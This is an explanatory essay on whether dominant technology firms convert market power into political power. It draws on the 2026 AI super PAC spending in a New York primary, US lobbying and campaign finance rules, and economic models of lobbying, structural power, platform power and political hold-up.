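# Do dominant technology firms convert market power into political power?

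## What market power and political power are, and how one could become the other

Since the telegraph era, critics have suspected dominant technology companies of using their commercial position to influence politics, and then using politics to protect that position. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, in *Political Power and Market Power*, trace the general question of whether market power becomes political power to the American lawyer Louis Brandeis, who raised it in 1914. People now ask it about the companies that build artificial intelligence.

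A recent case is the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, the state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law regulating AI. Leading the Future, a campaign network that wants light regulation and counts OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among its biggest donors, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million on his side, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who told the two companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Lasher also pledged to pursue the same regulation as Bores, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

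Whether either network exercised political power in that race depends on what the term means. Leading the Future spent money to defeat a candidate, who lost, but the seat went to someone with much the same policy. Much of the money also came from the private fortunes of investors and executives, which are distinct from a company's market power.

### The basic terms

Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, because its customers lack good alternatives. The competitive level is hard to observe, so researchers often measure concentration instead, which is the share of an industry's sales that goes to its few largest firms. Concentration is an imperfect sign of market power. Two large firms can constantly undercut each other and have little control over price, and a firm with a tiny share of all software sales may be the only practical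 supplier of a program that hospitals depend on.

Political power is the ability to change what governments decide, or what voters and officials will consider. It is hard to identify because doing so requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. A company that lobbies for a tax cut Congress was about to pass anyway is politically active but exercises no power. If nobody drafts a bill because a company is known to be hostile to it, that company has exercised considerable power, though there may be no document to prove it.

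### Where a firm's influence comes from

Dominant firms also tend to be large, belong to well-organized industries and have rich owners. Each of these traits brings influence by itself, and it is easy to mistake that influence for an effect of market power.

Market power gives a firm extra profit and a reason to spend it on politics. Cowgill and colleagues argue that when competing firms win a favorable law, price competition can pass the gain on to their customers, whereas a firm without close rivals keeps it. Market power also leaves customers, sometimes including the government, without an alternative supplier.

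An industry can be politically powerful even if none of its members has market power. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, discuss the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law against price discounts that favor big buyers. An association of wholesale grocers championed the law, and the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp regards it as one of the clearest cases in the history of competition law of a special interest capturing Congress.

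A firm's size gives it political influence through the jobs it provides and the taxes it pays. Wal-Mart gives little money to the members of Congress from Arkansas, its home state. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) write in *The Political Power of Firms* that it hardly needs to, because so many of those members' voters have a stake in the company that the members will listen anyway. Wal-Mart would have this influence even if it had ten equal rivals.

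Owners' personal wealth is the hardest to separate from the firm. Bombardini and Trebbi compare the roughly $288 million that Elon Musk spent on the 2024 election with the revenues of Tesla and SpaceX, which treats it as a kind of company spending. They cite research by Teso that gives this some support. It found that executives give more to members of Congress who join a committee that matters to their firm. But a founder can also give out of conviction, and an investor's fortune may come from different markets. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, for example, who gave Leading the Future $25 million each, are venture capitalists with stakes in many companies.

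The distinction matters for remedies because breaking up a dominant firm reduces its market power but may leave its shareholders as rich as before. McCarty and Shahshahani criticize an article by the legal scholars Zephyr Teachout and Lina Khan for often conflating size with concentration, although a policy against large firms would affect different companies than a policy against dominant ones.

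### The channels

Some influence is instrumental, meaning the firm seeks it on purpose. The largest expense is lobbying, which is paid work to influence legislators and officials directly. According to McCarty and Shahshahani, American businesses and associations spent $3.22 billion on federal lobbying in 2017. In the 2016 elections, business-linked campaign funds gave candidates $352 million, and business organizations spent another $135 million themselves.

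Lobbyists mainly provide information. Bombardini and Trebbi note that members of Congress had 19,315 bills and resolutions before them in the 2023–2025 session, and about 15 aides each. Companies can offer them scarce, though slanted, information such as technical analysis, job figures for the district and forecasts of how voters will react. Campaign money can help a sympathetic candidate win, lead candidates to adopt a friendlier platform, or secure a hearing or a favor from whoever holds the office. Firms also hire former officials and fund research and charities.

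Structural power arises because governments fear losing a company's investment, jobs or taxes, so officials may drop an idea without the company asking them to. Platform power arises because many consumers rely on a company's service and politicians do not want to anger them.

A firm can also withhold a service, or threaten to, in order to change a political decision. Withholding works best when users cannot easily switch, so it is much more closely tied to market power than a campaign donation is.

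Control over information is another possible source of political power. A company that ranks search results, orders a news feed or trains a chatbot can affect what voters and officials consider, whether or not anyone there intends it. Firms without such a service have to persuade by other means, and some have cheated. The energy company Entergy wanted approval for a power plant in New Orleans and paid for actors to speak as supporters at city council meetings. Bombardini and Trebbi report that this helped to win the approval, and that the council fined Entergy $5 million after the scheme became public.

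### American rules on lobbying and campaign money

Much of the research on corporate influence concerns the United States, because American law forces a good part of this activity into public files.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, contacts covered officials more than once, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying in any three-month period. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company with its own lobbyists must register once its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 in a quarter, and an outside lobbying firm must register once its income from a client exceeds $3,500. Quarterly reports list the sums, the general issues, and the chambers and agencies lobbied, but not which officials the lobbyist met or what the lobbyist said.

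The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a sample of these reports every year. In *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports. But the law does not require GAO to look for people who never registered. Bombardini and Trebbi give the example of former senator Tom Daschle, who joined a lobbying firm as a "special policy adviser" in 2005 and registered only in 2016, having purportedly stayed under the 20 percent line.

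Companies may not give their own funds to candidates for federal office, but they can set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects donations from executives, shareholders and their families. For 2025–2026, an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election and an established PAC may give up to $5,000, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits*.

Two court rulings in 2010 allowed far larger sums. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court let companies and unions spend freely on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates. An appeals court then held in *SpeechNow* that groups that only spend independently may accept contributions of any size, and these groups became known as super PACs. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) explains that they must file public reports and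 may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. *PACs, Super PACs and More*, by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, alleges that illegal coordination is common in both parties and that the FEC refuses to crack down on it. Super PACs also may not accept money from federal contractors, including technology companies that sell to the government, though executives of those companies can still give as individuals.

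Money can also pass through "social welfare" nonprofits, which do not have to publish their donors' names. Such a group may spend up to half its budget on politics and grant the rest to a similar group, which can do the same. Bombardini and Trebbi calculate that one dollar passed along this way pays for 50 cents of political spending, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, with the total approaching the whole dollar.

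Nonprofits also complicate the New York case. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes the groups that supported Bores as partly funded by Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. On the other side, Sledge names OpenAI's president and investors, rather than OpenAI itself, as the backers of Leading the Future.

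### Four steps from market power to political power

A firm converts market power into political power in four steps, and it can stop or fail at any of them.

| Step | What would count as evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has leverage | Customers or officials cannot easily replace its service; it earns profits that competition would have removed | Whether it ever uses the leverage |
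| It uses it | Lobbying reports, donations, a threat to withdraw a service | Whether anyone gives way |
| It gets the outcome | A law, ruling or election result differs from what would have happened anyway | Whether the result lasts |
| It keeps the outcome under challenge | The result survives a lawsuit, a new government or public anger | Whether it would survive a stronger challenge |

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Many firms have some leverage but don't use it. Only about 10 percent of American public companies lobbied the federal government in 2017, according to figures that McCarty and Shahshahani cite. If companies lobby more after a merger, that shows they are using their leverage, but Congress may still pass the law it would have passed anyway. Structural power fits these steps a little awkwardly, because officials may give way to a company that has done nothing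 if they anticipate how it would react.

Both networks spent money to influence the New York primary. Public First's candidate lost. Leading the Future was rid of an opponent, though perhaps not because of its advertisements, but it did not get a friendlier policy from the winner. More fundamentally, even a complete victory would have been weak evidence that market power had been converted into political power, because nobody has shown that much of the money came from market power.

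### Why influence is hard to measure

McCarty and Shahshahani concede that nobody can directly measure influence across the more than 42,000 participants in federal lobbying, so they use shares of lobbying expenditure as a proxy. They defend this choice with studies that link lobbying to policy gains. But spending can reflect threats to a company as much as its influence. The industries that spend the most on lobbying are typically heavily regulated, and pharmaceuticals and health products led in 2023 at about $384 million. A company under attack will also spend heavily on fights it goes on to lose.

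Even the amount of visible political spending is uncertain. For the Bores race alone, Sledge counts $21.3 million from federal records and Rogelberg $27 million. Bombardini and Trebbi try to capture more by adding up campaign gifts, lobbying, politically motivated charity, political connections and the votes of employees. For S&P 500 companies in 2015–2016, they estimate an average of about $7 million per firm, or 0.05 percent of revenue, excluding secret donations, which nobody can trace. This is very little compared with what a favorable law can be worth, perhaps because political money does not buy much or because firms seldom need to spend it.

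The second possibility is harder to study because the most effective threats leave the least evidence. Suppose a company tells a legislator that it will fund a challenger if a bill goes forward, and the legislator drops the bill. The company has won without spending anything. Bores warned that the campaign against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If the signal worked, researchers would have to look for bills that lawmakers decided not to introduce.

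Historical cases have a different weakness, because journalists and historians write mostly about open confrontations, in which a company did something brazen or a government struck back. They write less about quiet bargains, and hardly ever about firms that could have used their position and didn't. Famous cases can therefore prove that conversion is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

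### The AI developers and the dispute

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Google already had a dominant search engine before the current AI boom, while OpenAI and Anthropic are younger companies built around AI. They compete with one another and, as the New York race showed, do not always want the same laws. People disagree about how much market power any of them has in AI.

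There are three main views on whether dominant technology firms turn market power into political power. The first is that market power creates political power, which then protects the market power. The second is that a firm's political power depends on how badly governments and voters need the firm, and depends little on how much it spends on lobbying. The third is that firms are politically weaker than they look, because rivals, voters and officials can all stop them.

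These views differ on four questions: whether market concentration raises political spending, whether political spending buys laws and elections, whether firms use control of their services for political ends, and who prevails when a government pushes back. The first two matter most to people who worry about concentration itself, since their argument usually relies on lobbying and donations. Someone who thinks the problem is dependence could answer "no" to both and be just as worried.

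## The view that market power breeds political power

The idea that market power and political power reinforce each other is more than a century old, but only its recent advocates have focused on lobbying.

### From the Money Trust to Big Tech

In *Other People's Money* (1914), Brandeis attacked the "Money Trust", a small group of New York bankers around J. P. Morgan. They sat on the boards of the railroads and industrial companies that issued stocks and bonds. They also controlled many of the banks and life insurers that bought those securities, so they were often on both sides of the sale. Morgan had paid about $3 million for a majority of the shares in the insurer Equitable Life, which gave him control of more than $500 million in assets.

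Brandeis saw the danger in control over other people's money rather than in wealth alone. He called the Astor family's fortune inconsistent with democracy but no threat to political liberty, because the Astors had only the income from their own money. Morgan's group, by contrast, controlled other people's savings and could stop banks from lending to a rival. Brandeis compared this to the rise of Caesar Augustus, who became master of Rome by gradually uniting powers that are harmless in separate hands. He proposed requiring anyone who wanted to combine companies to justify it, and warned that "We must break the Money Trust or the Money Trust will break us." However, his evidence concerned the bankers' hold over companies rather than over Congress, and he argued the political danger mainly by analogy.

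By the 1970s, American courts judged mergers and monopolies almost entirely by their economic effects. Pitofsky (1979), in *The Political Content of Antitrust*, objected that Congress had also passed the antitrust laws for political reasons. He feared that concentrated economic power would breed antidemocratic pressure, and that a few executives would make decisions that everyone's welfare depends on. He also feared that the government would end up controlling the giant companies directly, since voters would never leave them unaccountable. In one of his examples, a rich family buys the leading newspaper in each of the twenty largest American cities. Papers in different cities hardly compete, so the purchases might pass an economic test, but Pitofsky thought antitrust law should be able to stop them if Congress failed to act.

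He made modest claims for his position. He thought efficiency should remain the main goal of antitrust, and he doubted that American industry was then concentrated enough to provoke nationalization.

The idea returned to prominence in the 2010s. In 2017 the economist Luigi Zingales described a "Medici vicious circle", in which economic power brings political power, which brings more economic power. The name refers to the family that controlled the Florentine Republic. Zingales did not think the circle was inevitable. According to *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021), he argued that it depends on conditions such as campaign finance law, the media market and the independence of prosecutors and courts.

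The legal scholar Tim Wu explicitly linked market concentration to lobbying in his 2018 book *The Curse of Bigness*. McCarty and Shahshahani quote his prediction that the more concentrated an industry becomes, "the more corrupted we can expect the political process to be." In *Tim Wu Goes After the Titans of the New Gilded Age*, Wu told Shay that he thinks other reforms to address inequality, such as a higher minimum wage or a different tax code, cannot substitute for antitrust because "concentrated industries lobby better" and can block them.

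Teachout and Khan (2014), in *Market Structure and Political Law*, go further and argue that large companies already govern, because they set policy, regulate markets and in effect levy taxes. Bank of America and Exxon, they write, govern people's lives in a way that a local ice cream store does not. For them, a company's power over the people who depend on it is political even if no official is involved. This definition of political power is wider than influence over governments and voters. Under it, a bank that raises its fees has political power even if it has no such influence, so evidence about lobbying can support or weaken only part of their case.

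These ideas have influenced policy. The Democratic Party's 2016 platform promised to use antitrust law against "excessively consolidated economic and political power", although the 2020 platform dropped the point about democracy. Khan later led the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies.

Critics dispute the proposed remedy as well as the claim that market power breeds political power. The economist Carl Shapiro, whom McCarty and Shahshahani cite, argues that courts would undermine the rule of law if they blocked mergers because of the firms' political power. Pitofsky had conceded that political aims are vague and that some judges might misuse them. But one can accept Shapiro's objection and still believe that mergers make firms politically stronger.

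### Why fewer firms may lobby more

Wu bases his prediction on a theory from the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. The theory concerns benefits that everyone in a group receives, whether or not they helped pay for them. A tariff on imported steel, for example, helps every domestic steelmaker, including those that gave nothing to the lobbying campaign. Each firm is therefore tempted to let the others pay, which economists call free riding.

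Suppose a tariff would be worth $100 million to an industry, and a campaign for it would cost $5 million. If the industry consists of 100 equal firms, each would gain $1 million. None would pay for the campaign alone, and at least six would have to split the bill to come out ahead. If there are only ten equal firms, each would gain $10 million, and any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit.

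Consumers face the same problem as the 100 firms, but a worse version of it. The tariff may cost each household a few dollars a year, so hardly anyone will organize against it. This is why Wu expects small, organized groups to beat large, disorganized ones.

One objection is that small firms can form a trade association, which politicians might even see as more representative than a single giant. Pitofsky expected such alliances to have the same trouble as cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Cartels with many members are hard to organize and maintain because the members have different costs and different ideas about how much to cooperate. The comparison is plausible but imperfect, because a cartel member can gain by secretly undercutting the agreed price, while a firm that cheats on a lobbying alliance saves only its dues. Pitofsky acknowledged that there were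 "little or no relevant data one way or another".

### A model of two firms that merge

A merger could increase lobbying even if firms did not free ride on each other's lobbying. In a model by Cowgill and colleagues, firms that already coordinate their lobbying perfectly still lobby more after they merge.

In the model, two firms sell the same product, and each unit costs 1 to make. The price is P = A + R − Q, where A is the size of the market, Q is the total quantity the firms produce, and R is a favor from a regulator that raises demand for their product. R could be the effect of a tariff on foreign competitors or of a rule that keeps new firms out. The regulator would rather grant no favor, because granting R lowers the regulator's payoff by wR²/2. The higher w is, the more reluctant the regulator. The firms offer the regulator something in return, which could be campaign contributions,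 useful information or bribes. After the regulator has chosen R, each firm decides how much to produce.

If A = 10 and w = 2, the regulator's loss is R². Without a favor, each firm makes 3 units, the price is 4 and the two firms earn a combined profit of 18. With a favor of R, they earn 2(9 + R)²/9. The regulator chooses the R that maximizes the industry's profit minus the regulator's loss. Raising R increases profit at a rate of 4(9 + R)/9 and the loss at a rate of 2R. The two rates are equal when R is 36/14, or about 2.57. The firms have to make up for the regulator's loss, so they pay about 6.61 in total.

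If the two firms merge, the profit becomes (9 + R)²/4. It then rises with R at a rate of (9 + R)/2, which equals 2R when R is 3. The merged firm therefore gets a larger favor and pays 9 for it. The same arithmetic works for an industry of ten equal firms.

| | Ten firms | Two firms | One merged firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry profit with no favor | 6.69 | 18 | 20.25 |
| Favor obtained (R) | 0.81 | 2.57 | 3 |
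| Industry profit with the favor, before payments | 7.95 | 29.76 | 36 |
| Total payments to the regulator | 0.66 | 6.61 | 9 |

With two firms, the payments must satisfy a theorem that Cowgill and colleagues take from Bernheim and Whinston. Each firm must pay enough to keep the regulator from leaving it out and making a deal with the other firm alone. In such a deal R would be 1.125, and the profits imply that each firm must pay at least 1.86 to prevent it. Together, the firms must also pay enough to keep the regulator from turning both away and granting nothing. That minimum is the full loss of 6.61, and it determines the total because it is higher than the two separate minimums combined, 3.72. If the firms split the total equally, each pays about 3.31.

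The merged firm pays more for the favor because it no longer loses part of the favor's value to competition. When R rises, two competing firms each produce more to profit from the stronger demand. The extra output lowers the price for both, but each firm ignores the other's loss. A merged firm takes the whole loss into account, so it produces less and keeps more of the favor's value. With very many firms, competition would remove nearly all the profit from the favor, and no firm would have a reason to pay for it.

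This is an effect of market power rather than size. The merged firm spends more on lobbying the regulator even though it sells only 6 units, compared with 7.71 for the two separate firms combined. Customers pay more because of both the reduced competition and the added lobbying. The merger would raise the price from 4 to 5.5 without lobbying, but raises it from 4.86 to 7 with lobbying.

The effect also depends on how concentrated the industry already is. If two of ten equal firms merge, total payments rise by about 0.13, compared with 2.39 when an industry's only two firms merge. Cowgill and colleagues likewise expect mergers to matter most in concentrated industries and among large firms.

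### The decision to start lobbying

Most American companies do not lobby, so Cowgill and colleagues add to their model a fixed cost that a firm must pay before it can lobby, such as the cost of setting up a policy department. Firms can again free ride, because each decides on its own whether to pay.

With the same numbers as before, a firm that lobbies alone obtains an R of 1.125. After paying the regulator, it is 1.125 better off than if nobody lobbied, so it will not spend more than that on a policy department. Its competitor gets the same favor for free. The competitor would gain only about 0.18 more by lobbying too, so it will not do so if a department costs more than that. A merged firm gains 6.75 from lobbying, so it could justify spending up to six times as much on a department as either firm would alone. The model therefore predicts that mergers will create new lobbyists as well as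 bigger lobbying budgets.

### When a merger reduces lobbying

All of this assumes that the firms want the same favor. Often they are competing for something only one of them can win, such as a government contract. Each then lobbies partly to cancel out the other's lobbying, and a merger removes that reason to lobby.

The 2022 version of the paper covered both cases. According to a VoxEU column by the same researchers, a merger should increase lobbying for policies that benefit every established firm in an industry, such as tariffs, and reduce lobbying for policies that benefit one firm at the others' expense, such as targeted subsidies. The 2024 version models only the first case and mentions the second as a reason to look at data, since theory alone cannot determine whether lobbying will rise or fall after a merger.

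This weakens Wu's general claim that more concentration means more corruption. Technology companies often lobby against each other, and if two such rivals merged, they might spend less on politics. That would not necessarily be an improvement, because rivals who fight over a law show officials the weaknesses in each other's arguments, and after a merger officials would no longer hear from one of them.

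The model also assumes that payments change policy. Its regulator always accepts a large enough payment, and no voters, courts or opposing groups intervene. The model can therefore explain why a firm with market power would want to spend more on politics, but it cannot show that the spending works.

### A feedback loop with a limit

The vicious circle also requires political power to protect market power. Foarta and colleagues model both halves of the circle together, in a market where two firms compete year after year. The leader has better technology and lower costs, and each firm can invest to improve its technology.

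A self-interested policymaker can help the leader by imposing a technical standard that the other firm cannot meet. The leader then has the market to itself and shares some of the extra profit with the policymaker. *The Understated Relationship Between Market Dominance and Political Influence*, a shorter account for general readers, gives real examples of such favoritism. Some American states let existing health care providers influence whether a new one may open, and states have given exclusive contracts to makers of baby formula.

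At first, as Zingales described, a technological lead brings political protection, which helps the leader get further ahead. But the leader needs protection less as its lead grows. Suppose it would earn 100 as a monopolist. If its competitor is close behind, it might earn only 60 without protection, so protection is worth 40. If the competitor is far behind, the leader might earn 95 anyway, and would pay at most 5 for protection.

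The policymaker does not want to become irrelevant. Once the lead passes a certain threshold, the policymaker removes the protection, hoping that the other firm will catch up and the leader will need help again. Foarta and colleagues call this "managed competition".

The limit on the loop does not help consumers. The leader knows it will lose its protection if it gets too far ahead, so it stops investing just before that point. The market settles into a protected monopoly in which technology stops improving. The leader's technology is never better, and usually worse, than if the policymaker had promised to protect it forever.

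In another version of the model, the excluded firm eventually leaves the market for good, so the policymaker can no longer threaten the leader with renewed competition. The leader becomes a permanent monopolist but invests more than it would have under ordinary competition. Less competition thus leads to better technology, because the policymaker loses its leverage over the leader.

The result only partly fits the Medici circle. In this model, the policymaker holds much of the power and uses it to extract money from the firm. Much also depends on the policy tool. A technical standard can shut out only a firm with worse technology, so it doesn't help a leading firm whose competitor's technology is equally good. The model also leaves out elections, which might replace the policymaker.

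### What the view predicts

McCarty and Shahshahani derive two predictions from Olson's logic. Concentrated industries should spend a larger share of revenue on politics, and as a few firms come to dominate a market, they should also dominate its lobbying. If the merger model is right, lobbying should rise after mergers, especially between large firms in the same industry, and some firms should lobby for the first time. A fair test has to account for company size, since big companies lobby more anyway. The evidence so far is mixed. Cowgill and colleagues found more lobbying after mergers, but McCarty and Shahshahani found no strong link between concentration and lobbying across industries.

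Researchers could also look at what merged firms lobby for. If the theory is right, merged firms should spend more on lobbying for rules that protect all established firms, such as licensing requirements, and less on lobbying for contracts and subsidies that the two firms used to compete for. Splitting up a dominant firm should have the opposite effect. A study that measures only total lobbying spending could miss these changes if the increase and decrease cancel out.

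For market power and political power to reinforce each other, the favors a firm wins must also protect it from competition. If they do, new competitors should find it harder to enter after a dominant firm has lobbied for a rule, and the firm's profit margins should hold up better than those of similar firms without such a rule. If a firm spends more on lobbying after a merger but competitors enter as easily as before, it has gained little from the spending.

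The simple circle and the model of managed competition predict different treatment for the most dominant firms. If the circle has no limit, the firm with the largest lead should receive the most protection. If Foarta and colleagues are right, officials should mainly protect leaders whose competitors are still close enough to threaten them, and should turn against a leader once it no longer needs their help.

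## The view that political power comes from dependence, not lobbying

In the lobbying model of Cowgill and colleagues, a firm must offer a regulator something in return for a favor. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets* that officials often favor business even when no company offers them anything, because they depend on what companies do.

### Governments need private investment

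In a market economy, companies decide whether to build factories and hire workers. A government cannot order them to do so, but voters blame it for high unemployment or falling living standards. Officials therefore try not to drive investment away, which gives companies structural power. Lindblom wrote that an official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" to grant business a privileged position. He later used the term "punishing recoil" for the loss of jobs and growth that officials fear.

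Hans Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies this argument to Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state with about 1.1 million workers. The factory was to start with 12,000 employees, and other German states wanted it too. To accommodate it, officials had to change zoning plans, arrange roads and water, and move a train station two kilometers. Even so, environmental reviews and appeals delayed Tesla's final permit, and the factory opened about eight months late.

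Tesla's influence, like Wal-Mart's in Arkansas, did not depend on market power. Lindblom was writing about business in general, so his argument explains why governments defer to large investors, but not why a dominant firm should have more political power than an equally large firm with rivals.

### Why business often loses

In *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power*, Vogel (1987) objected that Lindblom exaggerated how much the economy depends on investment decisions and underestimated how much politicians can influence them. A government can, for example, combine a new tax with a subsidy for the investment it wants to keep. Vogel also noted that doctors and train drivers, like companies, need an incentive to do their part, and they can strike. He agreed that companies have considerable political power, but thought they have it in the same way as other interest groups.

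Companies also lose many political battles. According to *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper, 2015), earlier scholars struggled to reconcile these losses with the idea that governments depend on business. More recent scholars treat structural power as something that varies between firms and countries, and that governments can also hold over firms.

Banks are a common example. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) notes that countries with larger financial sectors spent more on bank bailouts relative to the size of their economies. But the largest American banks make most of their money in the United States, so they also depend on the goodwill of American authorities. The bailouts are only weak evidence of power, because a larger banking sector can also have larger losses, which might have led even a government indifferent to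 the banks' wishes to spend more.

Fairfield (2015), in *Structural power in comparative political economy*, argues that researchers also have to consider what policymakers expect companies to do, and uses Chile's 2014 tax reform as an example. If a lobbyist convinces a minister that a tax will drive investment away, the minister may drop it even if the warning is false. Lobbying and dependence can therefore reinforce each other. Fairfield adds that popular mobilization can counteract both.

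### How users become political allies

Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their services because of a new regulation. Culpepper and Thelen (2019) argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* that the political influence of such companies comes mainly from their users, and they call this influence platform power.

On this view, a company first attracts a very large number of consumers, though it need not become a monopoly. It deals with them directly, usually through their phones, and over time they come to rely on its service in their daily lives. Politicians then expect these users to be angry at anyone who makes the service worse or more expensive, so they avoid proposing rules that might do so.

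Culpepper and Thelen compare platforms with electricity companies and with Lego. People depend on their electricity company but don't love it, and they want the government to stop it from overcharging them. They love Lego but could do without it. People both depend on platforms and love them, so they tend to side with the platforms against the government.

Culpepper and Thelen call market power a necessary but not sufficient condition for platform power. Companies like Uber and Lyft fit this claim a little awkwardly, because they compete for the same American riders. But a rule covering all ride-hailing apps would affect both companies, so riders could not escape it by switching. Politically, it matters most whether users have an alternative that the rule does not cover.

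A platform's users also need to vote where it is regulated. Most people who book an Airbnb apartment in New York live elsewhere, while the neighbors who worry about losing affordable housing live in the city. Airbnb faced a coalition of hotel unions, tenants, housing advocates and senior citizens there, and it tried to rally its hosts too late. In Europe, Airbnb took its case from city governments to the European Union, which has many more voters who travel. A representative of one consumer group complained that EU officials often treated Airbnb as the voice of consumers.

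Institutions also matter. Thelen told Good Authority that platforms find it easier to grow in the United States because unions are weak, regulators have overlapping responsibilities, and antitrust law favors companies that keep prices low.

### When users stop defending a platform

Users may turn on a company if they discover that its interests conflict with theirs. In 2018, news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. In a poll soon afterwards, 56 percent of American adults named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, while Google came second with 5 percent. California then passed a sweeping privacy law within a week of drafting it. Culpepper and Thelen say Facebook was vulnerable because of its break with its users, but they also mention that legislators were hurrying to preempt a ballot measure, so the scandal was probably only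 part of the reason for the law.

The alliance can also break when people think as citizens instead of as consumers. Someone who enjoys cheap rides may still object to a company that seems to undermine the tax system. Danish unions persuaded many people to object to Uber on these grounds. Culpepper and Thelen cite an experiment in Japan in which Naoi and Kume found that prompting people to think as consumers raised their support for free trade by up to 9 percent. The experiment was not about technology companies, but it suggests that the same person can hold different political views in different roles.

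Not every scandal has this effect. Culpepper and Thelen argue that shoppers are unlikely to mobilize against harsh working conditions at Amazon because those conditions help make its deliveries fast and cheap. They also think angry users soon forget. They therefore expect courts and competition authorities, which are better insulated from public opinion, to be the more lasting check on platforms.

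India's telecommunications regulator seems to fit this expectation. Facebook spent $45 million on a publicity campaign for Free Basics, a free but limited internet service, and urged people to send the regulator supportive comments. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an opinion poll, and ruled against the service in 2016. But opponents ran their own popular campaign, and Free Basics was too new for many Indians to depend on it, so the case does not clearly show whether regulators can resist a platform's users.

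### Political hold-up

In Culpepper and Thelen's account, people come to rely on a service because it is convenient. In *Market Power Is Power*, Gratton and Lee (2026) add that a company could design its technology so that voters will later be unwilling to regulate it. They call this the political hold-up problem.

In their model, voters can ban a harmful way of making a product before the company has developed it. The company then chooses a technology and cannot undo the choice. Voters see what it has built and decide by simple majority whether to keep or repeal the ban, or to introduce one if none exists. Finally, the company sets its price.

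But voters cannot commit to keeping the ban. The company can ignore it and develop a technology that is cheap to use without the ban but very expensive with it. The ban would then cost many voters more than it is worth to them, and they would repeal it.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a company could build a service in a clean version, worth 5 to each voter net of its price, or a dirty version, worth 6. The dirty version is more profitable, but it cannot run without doing harm of 4 to every voter, including those who don't use it. Before the company builds anything, voters would prefer the clean version, which leaves them with 5 rather than 2 (6 − 4). But once the company has built the dirty version, the clean one is available only if a rival offers it.

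| Situation after the company has built the dirty version | Value to each voter if they allow it | Value to each voter if they ban it | What voters do |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no substitute | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 | Keep it |
| A clean rival worth 5 exists | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 | Ban it |

The voters in the first row choose sensibly, since they get 2 instead of 0, but they would have had 5 if they could have committed to a ban in advance.

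Voters may ban the dirty service even if the rival is much worse. If the rival were worth only 3, every voter would still use the dirty service, because one person's choice hardly changes the total harm. But they would all vote to ban it, because it is worth only 2 after subtracting the harm. A company can therefore have every customer in the market and still lose the vote. It avoids a ban only if its service is better than the best clean alternative by at least as much as the harm it does.

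### Why the company needs market power

In Gratton and Lee's main model, a regulation raises the company's costs instead of shutting it down, and some people value the product more than others. The company can then avoid regulation if three conditions hold:

- The regulation would raise the price by at least as much as the harm each voter suffers.
- At least half of voters value the product so much that they would still buy it if the harm were added to its price.
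- The company earns more with the harmful technology than it would by complying with the regulation.

Each condition is related to market power. Economists often measure market power by the Lerner index, which is the gap between price and unit cost as a share of the price. If customers are equally sensitive to price changes at every price, the company's most profitable price is its unit cost divided by one minus the index. With an index of 0.5, a regulation that adds 2 to the unit cost raises the price by 4, which is enough to match a harm of 4. With an index of 0.2, the same regulation raises the price by only 2.5, which is less than the harm, so everyone would vote for it.

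Under this assumption about customers, Gratton and Lee prove that the company escapes regulation exactly when its Lerner index, market share and profits are all large enough. This is what they mean when they say market power *is* political power. But the result applies only if a suitable technology exists and the product matters to enough voters. A company with a monopoly on a specialized industrial machine, for example, may have a very high Lerner index but no influence over an election.

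The company may even reject the most efficient technology because voters could regulate it too easily. In that case, in the main model, the company and all consumers would be better off if the company had the legal right to set its own rules, because it would at least choose the efficient technology. This may not hold if the harm grows with the company's output.

### Why campaign finance reform would miss this channel

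In the toy example, the company gives nobody any money, so a ban on donations or stricter disclosure rules would not change the choice between 2 and 0. Gratton and Lee therefore argue that such reforms may target the wrong source of influence.

They think lobbying still matters, because a company that has made regulation harmful to voters wants politicians to know about the harm. They expect firms with more market power to do more of this informational lobbying and less trading of favors. Total lobbying spending could therefore rise or fall, so it can neither confirm nor refute the theory. This might also explain why McCarty and Shahshahani found no strong link between concentration and lobbying.

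Their main remedy is to make regulation harder to repeal. Suppose 70 percent of voters support a regulation in advance, and the company could later turn 60 percent against it. Under simple majority rule, voters would repeal it. If both passing and repealing it required two-thirds of the vote, the 70 percent could pass it but the 60 percent could not repeal it. The company would then have to develop a technology that works under the regulation. The remedy would fail if the company could turn 68 percent of voters against the regulation. Constitutional amendments and international treaties often need such large majorities.

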